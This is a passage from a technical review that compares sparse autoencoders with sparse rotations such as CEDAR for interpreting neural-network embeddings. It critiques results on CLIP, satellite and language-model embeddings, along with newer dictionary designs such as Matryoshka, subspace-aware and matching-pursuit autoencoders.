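For two larger models, the researchers used prompts that contradict facts learned in training, such as a text claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When prompted to complete the same statement again, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the text's answer about 60% of the time. The researchers then replaced parts of its embeddings with parts from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had learned no prize in training. Replacing one subspace of 256 dimensions made the model give the text's answer every time. When they altered only the first mention of the name, so that the model could no longer connect it with the claim in the text, replacing that subspace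 had no effect on how often the model gave the answer learned in training. A different subspace, of 64 dimensions, showed the opposite pattern. These results are harder to check than those for GPT-2 because nobody has worked out in detail how this model arrives at one answer or the other.

Without a top-k step, the method preserves all distances and loses no information, but it does not produce a sparse code or a list of named features. Each subspace has at least 32 dimensions with these settings, and Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for some of the small ones. The subspace for the previous token has to distinguish about 50,000 possible tokens with a few hundred dimensions at most. Giving each of those tokens a separate latent would still require an overcomplete dictionary inside that subspace.

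## Rotations and wide dictionaries compared

The published comparison between CEDAR and sparse autoencoders changes the dictionary width, the rule about signs and the encoder at once. A study of satellite embeddings and several experiments with random dictionaries separate some of the effects of these changes.

### CEDAR and four autoencoders on CLIP

Kubaty and colleagues trained CEDAR and four sparse autoencoders on CLIP embeddings of the ImageNet training images, then tested them on the validation images. CEDAR had 768 axes and each autoencoder had 6,144 latents. The first autoencoder used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and the second used the top-k rule. The third, BatchTopK, applied that rule to a whole batch of images, so some images could have more active latents than others. The fourth, a Matryoshka autoencoder, was also trained to reconstruct embeddings from nested parts of its code.

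To compare the methods at equal error, the researchers set values below a threshold to zero and adjusted the threshold for each method until it reached a chosen FVU. CKNNA here compares the neighbours of the original embeddings with those of the reconstructions.

| Method | Active latents at FVU 0.25 | Active latents at FVU 0.35 | CKNNA at FVU 0.25 | CKNNA at FVU 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 2.7 | 0.425 | 0.247 |
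| BatchTopK | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.416 | 0.323 |
| Top-k | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.444 | 0.352 |
| Matryoshka | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.405 | 0.296 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 27.3 | 6.8 | 0.339 | 0.247 |

BatchTopK needs the fewest active latents at both error levels, and CEDAR's disadvantage shrinks as the permitted error grows. The autoencoders could probably do better. BatchTopK was trained with 32 active latents and top-k with 64, so the threshold left both with a number of active latents far outside the range they were trained for. Their atoms also overlap, so removing one latent leaves the others with values suited to a different combination. CEDAR was trained with 1 to 19 active axes, and because those axes are perpendicular, the best value for each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. However, CEDAR is at a disadvantage on FVU, which measures squared errors, because it minimises absolute ones.

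A low count of active latents is also easier to reach with many atoms, whether or not the atoms represent real features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a dictionary of 6,144 atoms has room for several per class, while 768 axes are too few for one per class. At 1.6 active latents per image, BatchTopK is not far from the extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, in which a very wide dictionary has an atom near every embedding.

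### Counting the possible choices

Choosing one latent out of 6,144 conveys more information than choosing one axis out of 768. Kubaty and colleagues therefore also compute an information capacity, the natural logarithm of the number of ways to choose k active latents from n:

ln [n! / (k!(n − k)!)]

With k = 3, there are about 75 million ways to choose 3 of 768 axes and about 39 billion ways to choose 3 of 6,144 latents. The natural logarithms of these counts are 18.1 and 24.4 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

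At an FVU of 0.35, CEDAR needs 16.3 nats, more than BatchTopK's 13.3 but less than the 22.5 of the top-k autoencoder. At 0.25 it needs 57.4 nats and comes third, behind BatchTopK with 32.9 and top-k with 52.2.

The formula does not include signs. A CEDAR coordinate can be positive or negative, so counting its sign adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for each active axis. In the example with k = 3, the total rises from 18.1 to 20.2 nats, still below 24.4. At an FVU of 0.25, the signs add 8 nats and CEDAR drops to fourth place, behind the Matryoshka autoencoder at 59.5. At 0.35, they add less than 2 nats and the order stays the same.

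The formula also omits the numerical values of the active latents, which are more numerous for a method with more active latents. CEDAR therefore compares best at high error, where it uses few axes. Even there, BatchTopK has fewer active latents and a lower information capacity.

### Neighbours after the top-k step

The full rotation would score 1 on CKNNA, so CEDAR scores lower only because it discards coordinates. It scores about as well as the autoencoders at an FVU of 0.25, but ties with the ReLU autoencoder for last place at 0.35. Once the code is sparse, the rotation does not preserve neighbours better than a wide dictionary.

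A likely reason is that CEDAR's atoms are perpendicular. If only one coordinate is kept for each image, any two reconstructions, measured from the mean embedding, point in the same direction, in opposite directions or at right angles. Two images whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 then have reconstructions with a cosine of either 1 or 0. If atoms can overlap, two similar images may activate different latents and still have similar reconstructions. Overlap can therefore make distances between reconstructions more accurate, even though it makes distances between codes misleading.

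Because CKNNA is computed on reconstructions here, it does not test the direct comparison of sparse codes, where perpendicular atoms have their clearest advantage.

Kubaty and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings and applied it to the reconstructions. At an FVU of 0.25, the classifier's cross-entropy loss was 1.95 for BatchTopK and 2.09 for CEDAR. At 0.35, the losses were 3.33 and 3.35. Assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes would give a loss of 6.91. CEDAR keeps information about an image's class almost as well as BatchTopK, even where it loses more of the neighbours. The smallest differences in these results, such as 0.425 against 0.416 for CKNNA, could easily change with another training run.

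### Three user studies

CEDAR does better in the user studies. The first two used embeddings from CoCa, another model for images and captions, and compared CEDAR only with the Matryoshka autoencoder.

In the first study, 23 participants saw eight images, each with two lists of five concept names, and rated which list they preferred. CEDAR received more votes than the autoencoder for both slight and strong preference. In the second, 22 participants saw eight images, each with six names in random order, three from each method, and selected all the relevant ones. CEDAR's names for one image were "trees", "water" and "boat". Participants usually chose two or three of CEDAR's names and at most one of the autoencoder's.

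Eight images is a small sample, regardless of how many people rate them. The Matryoshka autoencoder had also needed nearly twice as many active latents as BatchTopK on CLIP, so it was not the strongest available baseline. Participants also judged the latents' names, and a consistent latent can have a poor name. For a photograph of a husky, the autoencoder's names included "marley" and "petrol", while CEDAR's included "dog" and "wolf". Marley is a well-known film dog, so the "marley" latent may have responded to dogs despite its unhelpful name.

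In the third study, 21 participants rated captions for ten images. For each image, a text decoder generated one caption each from the full embeddings, CEDAR's sparse version, and a sparse version without rotation. CEDAR's captions were rated almost as highly as those from the full embeddings, while most captions from the unrotated version received the lowest rating. This is good evidence that the original axes are a poor basis for a sparse code. The study did not include an autoencoder, so it does not show that a rotation is better than a wider dictionary. PCA axes might also have worked.

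### Satellite embeddings at equal sparsity

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) includes the baselines that the CLIP comparison lacks. It uses two public collections of embeddings, AlphaEarth (64 dimensions) and Tessera (128 dimensions), which describe each 10-metre square of land. The autoencoders had 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active per pixel, so the expansion factors were 16 for AlphaEarth and 8 for Tessera.

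One control was a BatchTopK autoencoder whose atoms stayed at their random starting directions while its encoder trained normally. The other baselines were PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds embeddings from non-negative amounts of non-negative parts. The table gives the FVU with 16 active latents or components:

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| 16 original dimensions with the most variance | 0.675 | 0.876 |
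| NMF | 0.316 | 0.497 |
| First 16 PCA axes, or 16 ICA axes | 0.304 | 0.481 |
| Random dictionary with trained encoder | 0.225 | 0.466 |
| PCA axes, 16 largest coefficients of each pixel | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.066 | 0.172 |
| Matryoshka | 0.030 | 0.086 |
| BatchTopK | 0.027 | 0.081 |

The ordinary PCA baseline uses the same 16 axes for every pixel, whereas an autoencoder selects latents separately for each. Applying CEDAR's rule to PCA, so that each pixel keeps its largest coefficients, closes 67% of the gap to BatchTopK on AlphaEarth and 50% on Tessera. Much of the autoencoders' apparent advantage over PCA therefore comes from selecting separately for each pixel, which needs no extra dimensions. The ICA baseline could not show a similar gain, because its 16 axes span the same subspace as the first 16 PCA axes and so give the same error.

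The remaining gap is large. BatchTopK leaves less than a third as much variance unexplained as PCA with free choice. A rotation trained for sparsity might narrow the gap further.

However, codes with the same number of active latents can carry different amounts of information. By the information-capacity formula, choosing 16 of 1,024 latents takes about 80 nats, while choosing 16 of 64 axes takes 34, or 45 with signs. If PCA keeps the 32 largest of AlphaEarth's 64 coefficients, the choice takes about 64 nats with signs, and the FVU is 0.02, slightly below BatchTopK's 0.027 with 16 latents. But the PCA code has twice as many values to record, and it is hardly sparse, since half its coordinates are active. Which method does better therefore depends on whether one counts active values or the nats needed to choose them.

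The random dictionary, whose atoms are not trained, leaves 22% of the variance unexplained on AlphaEarth, about eight times as much as BatchTopK. It beats the first 16 PCA axes there only because the embedding has as few as 64 dimensions. In 64 dimensions, the closest of 1,024 random directions to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.41 with it, compared with about 0.12 in 768 dimensions. In three other collections, with 320 or 768 dimensions, random dictionaries did worse than PCA, and trained ones still did best.

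### Concept scores that sparsity produces on its own

Benson and colleagues also tested whether latents match known concepts, such as water or cropland. They sorted classes from 14 maps into 20 concept groups. A latent counts as aligned with a group if, for at least one class in the group, the latent's value is higher on a random pixel of that class than on a random other pixel at least 65% of the time or at most 35% of the time, with ties counting half.

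On AlphaEarth, the median original dimension was aligned with 12 groups and the median PCA axis with 9. In the Matryoshka dictionary, 88% of the live latents (those that separated at least one class slightly better than chance) were aligned with at most one group, but this includes the 80% that were aligned with none. Only 8% were aligned with exactly one. The random dictionary did just as well by this measure, at 89%, and had more aligned latents, 234 compared with 136.

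A short calculation explains this. Suppose a latent is simply on or off, and is on for a share p of a class and a share q of other pixels. Its chance of ranking a pair correctly is

1/2 + (p − q)/2

To reach 65%, p must exceed q by 0.30. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent is on for only 1.6% of pixels, so only a few latents can be that closely aligned. This sparsity almost guarantees a low number of aligned groups, whatever the atoms represent.

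Benson and colleagues conclude from the PCA result that rotating the embedding does not stop its dimensions from mixing concepts. This holds for dense PCA axes, but it is weak evidence about CEDAR, which looks for sparse coordinates and then discards most of them. Testing the conclusion for CEDAR would require repeating the count on sparse rotated coordinates.

The results differ when the measure is how many of 159 map classes have at least one aligned latent. At a threshold of 60%, the original AlphaEarth dimensions covered 151 classes, PCA 153 and ICA 149. Matryoshka covered 146, BatchTopK 140 and the random dictionary 129. The 64 ICA axes covered slightly more classes than the 1,024 latents of any autoencoder. On Tessera, Matryoshka covered 117 classes and ICA 115. This measure does not penalise an axis for responding to many classes, so it favours dense axes as much as the previous measure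 favours sparse latents.

ICA did much worse on a third measure, the monosemanticity score that Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images have high values on the latent. Benson and colleagues found a mean score of 0.262 for ICA on AlphaEarth, the same score a constant latent would get. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.463 and 0.472, and the random dictionary scored 0.437.

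This is weaker evidence about the ICA axes than it seems, because the score first rescales each latent's values to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an axis has the value 1 on 5% of images, which all show boats, −1 on another 5%, which all show bread, and 0 on the rest. After rescaling, boats have the value 1, bread has 0 and all other images have 0.5. Pairs of boat images then receive only 1% of the total weight, so the score hardly differs from the average over all images. If two nonnegative latents represented the same axis, one for each sign, all the weight for each latent would be on a single concept. Scoring the positive and negative halves of each ICA axis separately would therefore make the comparison fairer.

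The score does separate trained dictionaries from random ones. The random dictionary reaches 83% to 87% of the trained dictionaries' gain over the constant latent on AlphaEarth, but only 64% to 66% on Tessera. Training the atoms therefore improves this score as well as reconstruction, although sparsity accounts for most of the score.

### Rotated axes inside a dictionary

The atoms that dominate a trained dictionary can lie close to axes that a rotation would find. In the Matryoshka dictionary for AlphaEarth, six latents accounted for 40% of the squared activity. For five of the first six PCA axes, the closest of the 1,024 atoms belonged to one of these latents, with absolute cosines between 0.51 and 0.79. Each latent covered only one end of its axis, as we would expect if latents cannot represent both signs. Benson and colleagues conclude that the dictionary splits the leading PCA axes into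 regional pieces.

They also tested whether distances between codes help predict a model's errors. The model predicted tree height in regions outside its training data, and they checked whether its errors were larger for pixels farther from the training pixels, weighting each dimension by its importance for the prediction. On AlphaEarth, distances between the autoencoder's sparse codes ranked the errors better than distances between embeddings in 77 of 88 tests, with a typical gain of 0.17 in rank correlation. Distances between untrained random sparse codes did so in 75. For elevation, the autoencoder's codes were better in only 41 of the 88. Changing the distances can therefore help with some tasks, but here the benefit did not depend on learning the right atoms.

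### Language models: an early benchmark

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison of rotations and sparse autoencoders on the language model Llama2-7B. Its benchmark tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the researchers replace the part of the embedding of "Paris" that seems to represent its continent with the corresponding part from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone.

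| Method | Score on new entities |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole embedding | 40.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, expansion factor 4 | 48.6% |
| Rotation trained to change the intended fact | 56.5% |
| Rotation trained also to preserve other facts | 60.1% |

The rotations that beat the autoencoder had the advantage of training on examples of the desired answers. PCA and the autoencoder learned their directions without labels, and a classifier then picked the relevant ones. The autoencoder scored lower than an edit that changed nothing, which would score about 50% because it would fail every time on the first rate and succeed every time on the second.

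The result shows that a rotation can isolate some facts in a language model if it is trained to find those particular facts. CEDAR is trained without target facts, and PCA, the only rotation in the table fitted without them, did worse than the autoencoder. Llama2-7B and this small autoencoder are also old, and later autoencoders have scored considerably higher on versions of the benchmark.

### Random dictionaries for language models

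*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained autoencoders with partly random ones on RAVEL and three other common tests. For Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries had 73,728 latents, an expansion factor of 32. One control froze the atoms at random directions, and another froze the encoder rows at random directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" control, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

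With 160 active latents, a trained autoencoder with learned activation thresholds had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.15. The FVU was 0.21 for the soft-frozen version, 0.42 with random atoms and 0.40 with random encoder rows. The soft-frozen version came closest to full training, but its dictionary can still learn a good deal, because a minimum cosine of 0.8 lets each atom turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random atom starts almost perpendicular to any given feature, and a turn of that size can raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.6. Fully random atoms are a stricter control, and they leave nearly three times as much variance unexplained as trained ones.

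The interpretability test needs a similar correction. It measures how well a language model can predict from a description when a latent activates. The score depends on the encoder, which trains freely in the soft-frozen control. When the encoder rows were random, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

The other two tests gave mixed results. When a classifier used only the most informative latent to recognise a concept, its accuracy was 0.70 for BatchTopK dictionaries with either random or trained atoms. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. On RAVEL, at the higher sparsity levels tested, trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, and those with random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, so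 the gain over that baseline with random atoms was between about a third and half of the gain with trained ones.

These controls all have the same width as the trained dictionaries, so they cannot show the effect of width. They show which scores can be high even when a dictionary has not learned the features. Reconstruction separates trained from random atoms most clearly, but a dictionary can reconstruct well without learning the right features.

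Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic embeddings, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They gave each autoencoder the correct width and sparsity level, and counted a feature as recovered if an atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, top-k recovered 43%, while BatchTopK and two other types recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

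No rotation could have found more than 100 of these features, but the top-k result shows that a wide dictionary can find thousands. BatchTopK failed at the same width and average sparsity, so the failure came from how training selected the active latents. That failure is also a reason for caution about the CLIP comparison, where BatchTopK needed the fewest active latents.

### Changing only the width

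Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of CLIP with expansion factors from 1 to 64 and a limit of 20 active latents on average. With no expansion, the best BatchTopK latent in each layer had a monosemanticity score between 0.57 and 0.73, while the best original neuron scored 0.01. They conclude that sparse reconstruction separates concepts even when the code is no wider than the embedding. It is plausible that the latents are more monosemantic than the neurons, but the gap is exaggerated because the rescaling that lowers the scores of ICA axes also lowers those of signed neurons.

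At an expansion factor of 64, the best latent in every layer scored 1.00. This does not show that wide dictionaries have better latents in general, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of latents, and a latent that responds to a few almost identical images can score close to 1. Benson and colleagues consider maximum scores comparable only between dictionaries of the same width. The scores also depend on the model used to measure image similarity. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), they are inflated when that model's embeddings cluster around a common direction, since any two images then have similar embeddings.

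The score tracks human judgement to some extent. When Pach and colleagues asked 71 people which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the two sets' scores differed most and 56% when they were nearly equal.

Totals, like maxima, can grow with dictionary width. Benson and colleagues calculated a total that adds up the aligned latents and gives less credit to those aligned with several groups. For untrained random dictionaries, this total rose from 16.3 with 64 atoms to 133.4 with 1,024.

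Reconstruction error is easier to compare across widths. On both satellite collections, going from 512 to 2,048 atoms with 16 active latents changed the FVU by less than 0.01. On AlphaEarth that could still be a third of the remaining error, but it is much smaller than the gap between the autoencoders and PCA. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and Leask widened the dictionary 32-fold at nearly constant sparsity and reduced the error by about 40%. The benefit of extra width depends on the embeddings and on how wide the dictionary already is.

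Another satellite collection, Copernicus-FM, comes close to testing an autoencoder without expansion. Its embeddings have 768 dimensions, and Benson and colleagues gave the autoencoder 1,024 atoms, only a third more. With 16 active latents, the autoencoder's FVU was 0.126, compared with 0.324 for the first 16 PCA axes and 0.876 for a random dictionary of the same size. A modest number of learned atoms was enough for a large gain over PCA, although some of that gain must again come from choosing latents separately for each input.

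On CLIP, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents would help separate the remaining causes. It could reproduce CEDAR's axes exactly, with one latent for each sign, so any improvement over CEDAR at equal sparsity would have to come from atoms that are not perpendicular or not in opposite pairs. Comparing it with an autoencoder of 6,144 latents, trained in the same way, would show what the additional 4,608 latents contribute.

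## Wide dictionaries built to waste less

Several research groups have kept the extra latents but changed how an autoencoder learns, selects or stores them. Most of these designs address one or two problems with wide dictionaries, and each increases reconstruction error, requires more computation or makes the latents harder to interpret.

### Nested dictionaries against absorption

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each embedding several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger and larger parts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a list of sizes m, ending with the full width n, and minimise

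Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αA

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and A is an extra term that revives dead latents. The encoder runs only once, so every reconstruction uses the same latent values. In the main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The earlier example with latents for "starts with S" and "short" shows how this discourages absorption. The smaller reconstruction uses only the first latent, and the larger uses both. The embedding of "short" is again g + s. If the second latent has absorbed the general feature, the first does not fire, and the smaller reconstruction has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the first latent fires. The larger reconstruction is exact either way. Absorption still frees one active latent for another feature, but it now lowers the total error only if that latent reduces the error elsewhere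 by more than 1.

With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 in the first-letter experiment, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder of the same width. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Bussmann and colleagues also trained small "meta" autoencoders on the atoms of both types. These explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka atoms and 55% for the BatchTopK atoms, so the Matryoshka atoms had less in common with one another.

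As the width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, almost all the Matryoshka autoencoders' scores stayed stable or improved, while those of other types often got worse. Much of the damage in wide dictionaries therefore depends on the training objective.

The drawbacks were modest. With 40 active latents, the FVU was 0.30 instead of 0.28, and training took about 50% longer. Giving less weight to the small reconstructions made the autoencoder's reconstructions more useful to the language model, but it also increased absorption. On networks trained on board games, the Matryoshka autoencoder had no clear advantage.

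Nesting also brings back a problem of narrow dictionaries. In the earlier hedging example, a single latent leaned about 13 degrees from the general feature towards the specific one. Now add a second latent and a second reconstruction with equal weight. The second latent corrects the error when both features are present, but it cannot be negative, so it cannot correct the lean when the general feature occurs alone. The expected loss is

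0.4 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

which is lowest at about 7 degrees. Nesting halves the lean that a single latent would have, but an ordinary dictionary with two latents could avoid it.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports a related distortion in a toy tree of 20 features, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents and children apart, but the atoms of siblings had negative cosines with one another. Hedging would have this effect. If a parent's atom contains a tenth as much of each child as of the parent itself, the atoms that complete the children's reconstructions have cosines of about −0.2 with one another.

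### A small core that survives retraining

Matryoshka training favours general latents, but it does not measure whether they affect the language model's predictions. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train the autoencoder repeatedly and keep a small core of latents each time. For every token, they multiply a latent's value by the rate at which the language model's prediction loss changes along that latent's atom, and take the absolute value. The latent's score is a high percentile, such as the 99th, of these results over many tokens. The core is the smallest set of latents whose scores add up to 90% of the total.

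The next cycle freezes the core's encoder rows and restarts everything else, including the core's atoms, from random values. After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, the last two cores shared 197 latents. Martin-Linares and Ling report that new autoencoders built around these 197 beat ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several standard benchmarks.

However, the limit on active latents does not apply to the core latents. A code with a nominal 40 active latents can have up to 197 more, so the main comparison is not at equal sparsity.

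The small core also does not show that the other 99.7% of latents are redundant, because only latents in the smallest nested part were candidates. Scoring by the 99th percentile gives zero to any latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens, however much it matters when it is active. The frozen latents also had an advantage in each new selection, because they did not have to compete for a place in the code. The method produces a stable set of frequent, influential latents that researchers can reuse, but it does not make the full dictionary any narrower.

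### Selecting groups of atoms

The covering theorem of Dalili and Mahdavi implies that a curved feature needs many atoms if only a few may be active at once. Their subspace-aware autoencoder, published in June 2026, avoids this by selecting groups of atoms. The encoder computes r values for each of K groups, pₖ = Eₖx, and keeps the s groups with the largest ‖pₖ‖. Every value in a selected group stays, whether positive or negative. The loss is

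‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

plus a term that revives dead groups. The matrix DₖEₖ turns an embedding into group k's contribution to the reconstruction. Its nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. The penalty shrinks dimensions that a group does not need, so a group of six atoms can use just two dimensions for a circle.

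This penalty also discourages the autoencoder from dividing a circle between groups, whereas the L1 penalty encouraged splitting. For a circle of radius 1, with λ = 0.1 and one active group, the lowest possible loss is 0.19 if one group covers the whole circle. If two groups each cover half, both still need two dimensions, and the loss rises to 0.33. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature and a sufficiently weak penalty, the best solution always uses one group.

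For GPT-2 Small they used 2,048 groups of six atoms with ten groups active, and for Mistral-7B 4,096 groups of eight, also with ten active. They compared these with standard autoencoders that other researchers had trained:

| | GPT-2, standard | GPT-2, subspace-aware | Mistral, standard | Mistral, subspace-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
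| Active values | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| FVU | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

The absorption measure considers only tokens that the main latents for a letter miss, and estimates how much of the first-letter information in the code comes from a few other latents. It does not measure how many tokens the main latents miss, so these percentages are not comparable with the Matryoshka absorption rates.

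The baselines differed in more than architecture, and the Mistral baseline had over three times as many active values. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 with the same data, number of tokens and training schedule, which allows a better comparison. Mean absorption was 11.4% for a top-k autoencoder, 19.2% for BatchTopK and 4.6% for the subspace-aware version. The subspace-aware version therefore reduced absorption by a factor of about 2.5 relative to top-k, instead of nearly 6. The FVU rose from 0.007 to 0.011, while automatic interpretability scores were almost the same. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the absorption measure was meant for latents that switch on separately, whereas the six values of a group switch on together.

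The slightly higher error is unsurprising, since the code has much less freedom. Choosing 10 of 2,048 groups takes about 61 nats, or 103 including the signs of all 60 values, while choosing 60 of 12,288 separate latents takes about 376 nats.

Training on half the tokens saves a lot of time because computing embeddings takes much longer than training the autoencoder. For Mistral-7B, a million tokens took 197 seconds to embed and about 8 seconds to train on. But the theory favours subspaces only for features with three or more dimensions, so it does not explain this saving for circles. The number of samples that suffices to learn a subspace grows as (t/ε)², where t is the feature's distance from the origin and ε is the permitted error. A standard autoencoder with one active atom needs a number that grows roughly as (t/ε)^(dᵢ − 1), where dᵢ is the feature's dimension. This growth is slower for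 a circle, where dᵢ = 2.

One group of six atoms in the GPT-2 dictionary responded to days, months, years and seasons, concepts for which an earlier autoencoder had used 35. However, the group is less specific than a latent for Monday, and its individual coordinates need not mean anything, because rotating them leaves the loss unchanged. Dalili and Mahdavi say they do not yet know how to find meaningful coordinates within a group. Sparse rotation could be a natural next step.

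They also recovered the cyclic order of the seasons from this group, but this is weak evidence because they first fitted a linear map from the average codes of the 12 months to evenly spaced points on a circle. With six coordinates to fit 12 points, even random averages would partly fit the circle.

### Choosing atoms one after another

A standard encoder scores all latents at once, so it cannot tell whether one latent already explains what another would add. Matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm, checks after every choice:

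1. Start with the residual r = x − b.
2. Find the atom with the largest dot product with r, and use that dot product as the latent's value.
3. Subtract the atom times this value from r, and return to step 2 until k steps are complete.

Costa and colleagues use these steps as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder and train the atoms with it. In the earlier example, with x = (1.3, 1.5) and atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the first step selects the third atom at 1.98. The residual is then (0.112, −0.084), so the second step selects the first atom at 0.112, leaving a squared error of 0.0071. Keeping the two largest dot products in a single pass left a squared error of 2.52. Orthogonal matching pursuit would reduce the error to zero with the same two latents as matching pursuit, because it recalculates all selected values after each step.

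The procedure also lets a dictionary contain similar atoms without activating them together. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just selected, so another atom with a cosine of 0.98 to it can have a dot product with the residual of at most 0.2 times the residual's length. That second atom may still be the best choice, but only if the residual points in the direction in which the two atoms differ.

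Costa and colleagues measured how closely a dictionary's atoms align by calculating the largest total of absolute cosines between one atom and a set of others. The total was higher for the full matching-pursuit dictionary than for standard dictionaries, but lower when they counted only atoms active on the same input. In the toy tree, the matching-pursuit dictionary was the only type they tested that recovered both the hierarchy and the angles between siblings, although it too failed when siblings overlapped strongly.

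With an expansion factor of 25, matching pursuit consistently explained more variance than standard autoencoders at similar sparsity levels on embeddings from four image models, including CLIP. Its error also never rises when the user allows another active latent, whereas a top-k autoencoder's error can, because its atoms were trained for a fixed number of active latents. When trained on both images and captions, standard autoencoders mostly learned separate latents for the two, while matching pursuit learned more latents that responded to both.

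These results suggest that the standard encoder causes some of the error and duplication that critics attribute to width. But matching pursuit has to compare the residual with the whole dictionary at every step, so a code with 64 active latents needs 64 rounds of selection. It is also greedy, so it never reverses an early choice, and Costa and colleagues warn that it may be brittle in heavy noise.

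Comparing codes directly may even become less reliable, because a dictionary with more atoms that are nearly parallel can give similar inputs distant codes in more ways.

### Latents that can be negative

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) observe in *AbsTopK* that a standard encoder resembles one step of an iterative sparse coding algorithm. Each step adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then applies a rule that makes the code sparse. For nonnegative codes, an L1 penalty gives a shifted ReLU, and a limit of k nonzero values gives the top-k rule. If values can also be negative, the same limit gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes, along with their signs. CEDAR applies this rule to its rotated axes.

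In one example, a single latent had positive values for "man" and negative values for "woman". Signed values also make the distances between opposite inputs more accurate. If two inputs lie at 1 and −1 on an axis, their signed codes are also 2 apart, whereas the codes from two nonnegative latents are only 1.41 apart.

Zhu and colleagues report better reconstruction and interpretability than top-k autoencoders on four language models, and gains on probing and steering tasks. But in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing signed activations reduced reconstruction error by about 30% to 40% on synthetic data and increased it on embeddings from a language model and a vision model. Different training procedures may explain the disagreement.

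Allowing latents to take negative values can reduce the number needed by at most half, and it helps readers only if the features at the two ends of an axis are related. When unrelated features share an axis, as in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, two nonnegative latents are easier to read.

### Penalties on similar atoms

Another approach adds a penalty for overlap between atoms. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses this term with a top-k autoencoder:

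λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of different atoms. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a similar method from 2025, OrtSAE, which splits the dictionary into chunks and penalises high cosine similarity between atoms in the same chunk.

Such a penalty discourages both splitting and absorption. The two split base64 atoms have a cosine of 0.8, which adds 0.64λ to the loss. An atom that has fully absorbed a general feature has a cosine of 0.71 with that feature's atom, which adds 0.5λ. The unsplit and unabsorbed atoms in these examples are perpendicular and add nothing, but using them requires more active latents.

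The penalty cannot fall to zero in an overcomplete dictionary. For 6,144 atoms of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the calculation behind the Welch bound shows that the squared cosines between pairs add up to at least 21,504. Random directions reach about 24,600, only 14% more, so a low total is weak evidence that the atoms match features. A pair of identical atoms adds only 1 to the total. The penalty pushes hardest on the most similar pairs, but it pushes redundant atoms apart no harder than equally similar atoms that represent two related features the network places close together.

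Two newer methods are more selective. *MetaSAEs* penalises atoms that a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild from a few components, like the "Einstein" atom. *C²R* (2026) uses the squared cosine only to decide which pairs to penalise, and scales the penalty by how active the latents are, which is meant to protect rare features. Adding the C²R penalty to OrtSAE improved the results further, so C²R and OrtSAE seem to correct partly different problems.

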